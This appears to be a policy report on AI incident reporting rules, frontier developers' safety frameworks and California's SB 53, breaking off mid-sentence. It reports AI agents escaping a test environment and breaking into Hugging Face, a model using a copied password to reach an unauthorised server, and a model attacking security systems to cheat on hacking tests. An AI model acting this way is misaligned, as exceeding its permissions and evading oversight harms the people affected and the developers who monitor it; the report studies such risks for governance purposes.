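# How incomplete or poor reporting rules affect AI developers' preparedness for severe risks

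## What reporting duties are and how they could affect preparedness

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give safety information to the public or to an authority. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plants have long had such duties. The duties on companies that build the most capable AI models are recent and differ considerably from place to place. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count only China, the European Union, California and South Korea as having adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York has since passed a law that borrows California's definition of a reportable event, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The usual reason for such duties is that developers know far more than outsiders about how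 their models fail. Researchers disagree about whether requiring developers to share this information also makes them better prepared.

This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that train them, called frontier developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes danger in its definition of frontier models, describing them as highly capable models that could "pose severe risks to public safety". Lawmakers tend to prefer criteria that are easier to measure. Several laws use the amount of computing power spent on training, as did a 2023 US executive order, which set its initial threshold at 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences).

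Preparedness means a developer's demonstrated ability to foresee, detect, contain and recover from severe harm involving its models. China's emergency response framework divides similar work into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The first two have to be in place before an incident, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses this point to argue for written company safety policies. The timing also makes preparedness hard to observe, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has a working warning system until something goes wrong or somebody checks.

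A reporting regime is the set of rules and channels that decide who must report what, to whom, and how fast.

### A policy, a test result and an incident

A developer can publish a policy, publish a model's test results, or report an incident, and public discussion often groups these together as transparency. The policy is a safety framework, which sets out in advance which severe risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set danger level. Test results appear in a system card, which the developer publishes with a particular model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. An incident report describes a specific event, including when it happened, what the model did and what the consequences were. A company could publish an excellent framework and a thorough system card and still tell nobody when a model gets around its controls.

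Test results cannot replace incident reports either. Many risks depend on context and may appear only after release, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades AI governance arrangements, scores disclosure and incident reporting separately. Its criteria for incident reporting cover near-misses and official records of cases that authorities have handled.

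The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" only for the formal notice sent to an authority after a defined event. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and goes in several directions, while incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it. A developer could promptly report a model it had lost control of without knowing how to stop it.

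### Incomplete regimes and low-quality reports

Reporting rules are incomplete when they leave out relevant companies, events or stages of development. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write its own software, and the model copies a password from a settings file and uses it to open a server it had no permission to access. An engineer notices and changes the password, and no harm follows. If the law requires reports only of actual harm from released products, the company does not have to report the incident, and a rival that runs a similar model in a similar way learns nothing from it.

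According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already occurred, so it leaves out near-misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Internal use is even harder to cover. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed US federal act, and found gaps in all four. Models that a company runs only for itself often have fewer safeguards than the version customers get, and wider permissions, such as the power to change code or start training runs. They also change continuously, which fits badly with rules designed around a single assessment at release. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors, who usually expose a product's faults, never see these models.

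Low-quality reporting is a separate problem, in which a developer files a report that is late, vague, selective or impossible to check. Suppose the same developer sells its model, and the model wrecks a customer's backup system. On the last day allowed, the company tells the authority that a model "behaved unexpectedly in a customer environment" and that it has "mitigated the issue". It doesn't provide the model version, a log or the cause. The company may have complied with the rules, but nobody could use its report to prevent the next case.

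Vague reporting rules make it easier for companies to avoid disclosing problems. Wei and Heim describe a case in which the US road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents car makers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered in confusing language, or denied that the problem concerned safety, and one of them later recalled cars for the same fault. Short deadlines can also reduce the quality of reports, since a report due within days is unlikely to identify a root cause. Regulators could ask for a short notice first and let the company amend it as its investigation continues, an approach Wei and Heim think may suit severe AI incidents.

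### The argument for reporting

Kolt and colleagues make the fullest general case for reporting, based on three goals. The first is risk awareness, since developers, officials and outside experts need to know when and how models fail. The second is regulatory visibility, since officials need to see how a technology works and how people use it to decide sensibly what to regulate. The third, better industry practice, bears most directly on preparedness. A developer that hears about a new dangerous capability elsewhere can revise its own danger levels, emergency plans, internal audits or customer checks. Scrutiny would also put pressure on less careful firms, since outsiders could test a company's safety claims against what it had reported.

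Under the proposed scheme, only government receives details of training runs, computing resources and planned applications. Information about risks, harms and safeguards, explicitly including near-misses, also goes to other developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society. Developers receive this information only if they contribute to it, a reciprocity rule meant to prevent free-riding. The proposal also includes anonymous reporting among companies, legal protection for firms that report in good faith, and penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting.

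This is a proposed design, supported by comparisons with aviation, healthcare and finance. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind and two of his co-authors worked there, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry it would bind. The paper's list of obstacles includes some of the best objections to reporting duties.

### From weak reporting to an unprepared developer

The link from reporting to preparedness has several parts, some much better supported than others.

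A company can report only what it has noticed, so a firm reporting duty with a deadline gives it a reason to pay for monitoring and keep logs. Without that pressure, monitoring competes with everything else for money and staff. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases, so monitoring clearly has room to improve. Such incidents need not involve severe harm, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how well developers would detect problems with a dangerous model. An investigator also needs a record of what users asked, what actions an AI agent took, and who changed its permissions and when. A company that never expected to explain an incident may not have kept one.

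If the duty to report begins only when a company knows of an incident, the easiest way to comply is to look for fewer incidents. A reporting rule without a monitoring rule could therefore discourage monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap.

Weak reporting also keeps AI developers from learning from each other's failures. If a safeguard fails at one developer and its competitors aren't told, they may discover the same weakness only when their own safeguards fail. Developers can share this information without a law requiring it. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it is assessing its own programme and gives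 no figures. Companies outside the agreement do not receive the shared information.

In other fields, most safety events do no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near-misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow similar proportions. If they do, reporting rules that cover only deaths, injuries and wrecked infrastructure would miss nearly all the early warnings of such harm, leaving developers with less evidence to plan with.

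Finally, if nobody outside can check a developer's claims, its mistakes about its own safeguards can last. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this step. David Rein, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. British and US government testers, with access to non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters, found ways around them, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their defences. These outsiders found flaws that the developers had missed, but they did so through cooperative arrangements that gave them access to the systems themselves. A compulsory written summary is a much weaker check.

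Governments also need to prepare, since a severe incident could be more than any single company can handle. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering, suggests that companies share their detailed accounts of how a loss could occur, so that officials can write and rehearse response plans. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. Someone has to analyse the reports and make changes in response.

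### The case against

Even without a law, a developer has reason to fear a catastrophe, because it would lose customers and staff and might not survive. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more disclosure, observe that finding worrying uses of internal models is in a developer's own interest because it can then act before they escalate. Evidence from cybersecurity offers some support. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) describes research in which people in that field generally thought the benefits to firms of preventing breaches far outweighed the risk that documents from this work would later be used as evidence against them.

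This argument is sound but incomplete, because a company weighs its own potential losses, and the worst accidents could cost other people many times what the company is worth. Competition also pushes the company to focus more on the short term. Self-interest should therefore produce a fair amount of preparedness, but there is no reason to expect enough for the rarest and largest harms.

A subtler objection is that mandatory disclosure can discourage firms from investigating risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can investigate the dangers of their products before selling them. Given what firms already know, mandatory disclosure is better for buyers, but in the model firms investigate more when they can withhold bad news. As an invented example, suppose a safety test costs a firm 10, and is equally likely to produce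 a good result that earns it 40 or a bad one that loses it 40. If the firm must publish either result, the expected gain and loss cancel out, so the test would leave it 10 worse off on average and it does not test. If the firm may stay silent, and buyers cannot tell its silence from that of a firm that never tested, it gains 40 half the time and loses nothing the other half. Its average gain is then 20, or 10 after paying for the test, so it tests.

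This objection matters most for preparedness, because a developer that has privately found a flaw can at least plan for it. Kolt and colleagues concede that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The model's result depends on firms being free not to test. A rule that requires testing as well as disclosure removes that freedom, although it cannot easily make a reluctant company test thoroughly. The result also depends on the liability rule. In an earlier version of the model, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found the same effect where firms pay only for negligence, but under strict liability, where they pay for harm regardless of fault, the two disclosure rules are equivalent.

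Reporting duties can also add paperwork without improving preparedness. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions will bury serious reports among trivial ones, that tight deadlines will make reports unreliable, and that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond. Its members would bear these duties and so have an interest in keeping them narrow, but the concern has some basis. US cybersecurity had at least 45 incident-reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates, which Wei and Heim cite as an example of how fragmentation hinders learning. Reporting may also take time from the specialists needed to fix the problem.

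Troubling evidence from cybersecurity suggests that legal risk can make companies less candid about their failures. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers, fearing that documents would surface in later lawsuits, often told outside investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who inside the company could see the findings, and increasingly asked for no final report. They conclude that these practices may stop a company from learning from its own breach. If AI developers behaved the same way, harsher reporting rules could leave them with less detailed records than they would have kept for themselves.

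Interviews cannot establish how common the practice is or how much harm it does. The lawyers mainly feared litigation, and the remedy that Schwarcz and colleagues propose would keep the internal response confidential but add a duty to hand over specific forensic evidence. Doctors seem to respond to this kind of protection. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim also find that reporting systems rarely manage to serve both learning and punishment, because the two require opposite designs. The candour problem is therefore a much stronger argument against using one channel for everything than against reporting itself.

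### What evidence would tell the two apart

A useful measure of whether reporting duties improve preparedness has to come from somewhere other than the companies that file the reports, because the number of reports is hard to interpret. It could rise because there were more failures or because companies got better at detecting them, and it could fall because models became safer or companies reported less.

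Research on data breaches has used consumers' complaints as such a measure. Kesari (2023), whose results Wei and Heim summarise, found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Because the complaints came from consumers, companies could not improve the figures by keeping silent. The figures do not explain why complaints fell. Companies may have become more careful, or officials may have acted on what they learned.

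AI has no comparable statistic, since severe harms are rare and frontier developers are few. Evidence about preparedness has to come from earlier steps, such as how developers detect and record incidents. If reporting duties work as their supporters expect, developers under them should notice incidents sooner, find more of them through their own monitoring before outsiders report them, keep logs good enough to reconstruct events, and stop repeating one another's failures. If the critics are right, developers will file many more reports but detect incidents no faster, test less aggressively, and write shorter internal accounts. The best evidence for either view would come from comparing firms that a law covers with similar firms that it does not, or the same firms before and after it took effect. The AI agent incidents of 2026 provide some of the dates needed, but too few cases for such a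 comparison. That evidence has to come from older industries, which have many more firms and accidents.

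## What developers' own safety frameworks ask of them

Frontier developers began writing rules for severe risks before any law required them to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a proposal METR made in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at an international summit in Seoul, these companies and several others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step towards common standards. METR later counted twelve developers with published policies, and some laws, starting with California's, now require publication.

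A framework consists mostly of if-then rules. For each severe harm it covers, such as help with biological weapons, the developer describes how capable a model would have to be to pose that danger. If tests show that a model is that capable, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Someone at the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to continue. The early policies that METR compared also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were not good enough.

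### Danger levels and tests

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It uses two danger levels, High and the more serious Critical. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible.

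Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) covers a wider range of weapons, including nuclear ones. It also covers cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and harmful manipulation (a model changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale). In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower levels for some of these risks, so that certain precautions start when the possible harm is significant but not yet severe.

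Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could help a well-funded team develop novel weapons that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The other two cover models trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage, and models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI has since declared a model Critical.

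Because safeguards take time to build, a test is most useful if it gives a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, and reaching one triggers a closer analysis and a response plan. A test can miss an ability if the testers don't try hard enough to bring it out. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It considered the resulting risk low, but it was assessing its own tests.

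### Before training, internal use and release

The frameworks set their strictest requirements for release and their loosest for training. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, although it can skip this step for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. If the model has reached a critical level, the company can release it only if an internal body accepts a written argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. That body may consider what rivals have done. For example, if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections, Google DeepMind can reason that its own release would add little danger.

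Google DeepMind's rules for internal use depend on the type of risk. If a model could help outsiders build weapons or attack computers, the company requires safeguards on its use only for external release, because it reasons that background checks and access restrictions deal with the risk from its own staff. If a model could automate AI research or evade oversight, the safeguards also apply to "high-risk" internal use. In both cases, development can continue without these safeguards if the company judges that it protects the model's weights adequately.

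Anthropic has to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. This partly closes the gap that Kwon and Casper found in the law's coverage of internal use. But Anthropic doesn't have to hold the model back in the meantime, so staff could be relying on it for weeks before outsiders learn of the risk. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind generally requires a risk assessment to be finished before a new training run starts.

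### Who decides and who sees the reasoning

Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe how Anthropic's models could cause catastrophe, what its tests found, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It covers every publicly available model and some internal ones, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

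Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, receive it afterwards, but must approve it themselves if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger rivals already create. The public sees a version with some passages removed, but at least 200 employees see the full version and can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. This is a useful check on selective reporting because those employees may know what the company has left out.

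Outside review is more limited. Anthropic must obtain it only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report is so heavily redacted that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic also promises an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its procedures, but not on whether its decisions were sound.

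At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews models and advises the leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind discloses less about who decides. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison of the 2025 frameworks, names three Google councils that might review a response plan. The governance section of DeepMind's 2026 framework is one paragraph long and names none. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, welcomes the new lower danger levels but criticises the thin governance section and the continued reliance on internal judgement. The limited disclosure makes it hard for outsiders to establish who was responsible if a decision turns out badly.

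### GPT-6 Astra under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is the clearest example of a framework in use. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

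In early August, tests showed that OpenAI's unreleased Astra was much better at programming and hacking than its predecessors. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof. If it had required proof, it could have carried on as before for the three and a half weeks it took to finish the assessment. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations, describes the same practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out.

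A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore moved tests into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and protected its weights more strongly. The company also began monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. Eleven days later, a significant amount of that work was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

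The pause shows that OpenAI had been working on Astra under controls it later considered too weak, after learning what the model could do. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can measure an ability before training produces it. But it means the rules for developing a Critical model take effect only when the company already has one, or something close to it.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra did far better than Sol on it and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer running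 it, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

Before release, OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI set very hard hacking tasks that the models could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is its framework's standard for release.

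A refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a patient attacker who can keep rephrasing a request, so much of the protection depended on monitoring and on who could use the model. OpenAI planned to give access to the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and later to more people who defend computer systems. The wider release, which began on 3 September, had tighter limits.

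OpenAI followed its own rules here, and they delayed work that the company wanted to do. But OpenAI decided both how dangerous Astra was and whether the safeguards were good enough, and it had a large commercial interest in deciding that they were. It said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model, but did not make release depend on their agreement. It also said it made the 7 August announcement for the sake of transparency and cited no rule that required it, so another developer with the same test results might have told nobody.

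### Safety cases before training

OpenAI concluded in August that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. Its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover some runs and tests in which models used tools. In July, its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during one such test. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

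The system uses a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the work it monitors. OpenAI tested it by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like when it built the system, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar attack.

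On 28 September, OpenAI went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for decisions about both developing and deploying AI models.

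A safety case requires a developer to state what its test results are supposed to prove. A company claiming that a model in training cannot reach the internet, for example, would have to show that the barriers work, that the people who attacked them were at least as skilled as the model, and that staff would notice a failure in time to stop the run. A reviewer can then look for the weakest of these claims. If the company only publishes a list of tests, a reviewer may not notice that it never checked whether staff would respond to an alarm.

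The other companies' policies already included safety cases in a different form. Google DeepMind requires one before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, and Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry ask developers for "a strong argument" about each danger. OpenAI's proposal is more demanding because it applies to training, when the company knows least about the model. In September, OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration, and it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also says that frontier training should take place without live internet access. It commits less firmly to involving the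 Safety Advisory Group, writing only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with it.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic had removed a condition for training while OpenAI was adding some. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, it could deploy a model if the model's abilities were well below the danger thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. If it could not put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. These duties applied no matter what other companies did.

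The February 2026 rewrite made the promise depend on competitors. Anthropic now commits to delaying development or release in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

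Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones and lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable, but neither promise covers the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together, one of them is careless, and competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but outsiders can't hold it to that as they could have held it to the earlier commitment.

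The same rewrite introduced the Risk Reports, so Anthropic gave up part of a promise about its conduct and took on a larger duty to explain itself. The effect on its preparedness depends on whether anyone can act on what the reports contain. Employees, the board and the Trust may be able to, but the public can only object.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

Critics complain that a company which writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying that it did not fit the new criteria (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* found this reasoning entirely unpersuasive, noting that the framework's first version had included a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*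 welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

In a smaller example, Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the short deadline had led to rushed testing and that the delay had improved the results. This may well be true, but a company that found the tests burdensome could have given the same explanation.

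The usual reply is that fixed rules would become outdated too quickly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that nuclear regulators can calculate risks because they know which accidents to look for, whereas AI developers have to plan for models that do not yet exist. Mature methods could take decades to develop. He therefore recommends that companies publish rough commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should focus less on how rigorous a framework is and more on how often the company updates it and whether the company resolves the questions it has left open.

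Anthropic has done well by that measure, with five versions between February and July 2026 and a public log of the changes. Its experience also supports Karnofsky's point about ageing. It has rewritten its definition of automated research twice since February because it keeps finding cases that the wording handles badly. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is another example, because the test cannot measure progress beyond that score.

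The Astra case also shows that some parts of a framework become outdated much faster than others. OpenAI had to replace its test within months, but its description of a Critical model still identified the danger after more than a year. A law could set such descriptions and leave the choice of tests to developers. It could also require a company to justify a change to an independent body before the change takes effect. Companies need the flexibility to update their tests, but that does not justify letting them decide alone when a promise to stop no longer applies. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause mainly because it could not rely on its competitors, not because it had learned that the old thresholds were mistaken. Common rules could reduce that problem.

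There is already some evidence that outside rules can limit a company's choices. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list of risks, but a year later it included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. The company can no longer leave the risk out altogether, though the framework covers it only briefly and tentatively, and OpenAI still prefers to deal with manipulation by monitoring models after release.

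### Incident response

The frameworks are weakest on what happens when something goes wrong. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that grades AI companies, found no information on public frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. All three had, however, published accounts of how criminals and hostile governments misused their models. OpenAI also told the Institute that it had formal response plans, staff on call, and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide, which it had used when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

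OpenAI has since filled much of this gap. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company collects warnings from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff rate the severity of each incident, contain it and look for its root cause. They then check whether any law requires a report and, if so, send one within the deadline. The framework applies mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases that involve evading oversight. OpenAI's summary of the plan omits its severity ratings and internal time limits, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly it would work.

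Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, omits the company's 2025 promise to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed more than its second level of protection. It also contains no commitment to report incidents to an authority, although Anthropic deals with legal requirements such as California's in separate documents. The policy does set an ambitious record-keeping goal, called "eyes on everything", which is to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic describes goals of this kind as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

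Google DeepMind has kept the wording that the Institute quoted in 2025. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company will "aim to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This could include test results and plans for reducing the risk. The promise covers dangerous models rather than incidents in general, so a serious failure by a model below the critical level would not trigger it. It also has no deadline, and Google DeepMind decides whether the conditions are met.

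Drills have received even less attention. OpenAI's original 2023 framework included "safety drills" to test how the company would cope with an emergency, as *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* noted with approval. The current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks do not promise any. The Chinese developer Z.ai made the most detailed claim, telling the Institute in 2025 that it had held at least one full emergency drill in the previous year. It also claimed to have a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Nobody outside Z.ai appears to have verified these claims, but an inspector could check them before an incident, which would be much harder to do with a promise to respond appropriately.

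## California's frontier AI law and the laws that followed it

California was the first US state to turn many of these voluntary promises into legal duties. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts to advise him. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) shaped the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out SB 1047's safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, shutdown requirement and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

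The experts called their approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 requires companies to produce some of that evidence. They hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose what they have done. Public authorities then check their claims.

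Singer and three other contributors to the Carnegie study also worked on the 2025 report, so they are partly reviewing their own idea. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports. The study still treats SB 53 as only a first step. It identifies several unsettled questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should prioritize incident reports. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to test models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

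### Who has to publish what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left them for a future law.

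SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights, incident response and the risks of internal use. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company with weak precautions could comply by describing them honestly.

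A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law would therefore allow a retreat like Anthropic's from its promise to pause, as long as the company explained it. Large developers can face a penalty for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less, but also means they can no longer quietly ignore a promise they have left in the document.

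Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report can be limited to basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

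A company doesn't need a transparency report for models it keeps for its own use. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. This gives the state some information about the internal systems that Kwon and Casper worry about. But the office sees only a summary of the company's own assessment, and a model in continuous development can change a great deal in three months.

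The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the omissions where they can, and must keep the originals for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, which gives companies some reason not to hide too much.

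### What counts as a critical safety incident

The reporting duty depends on a definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to be doing one of three things:

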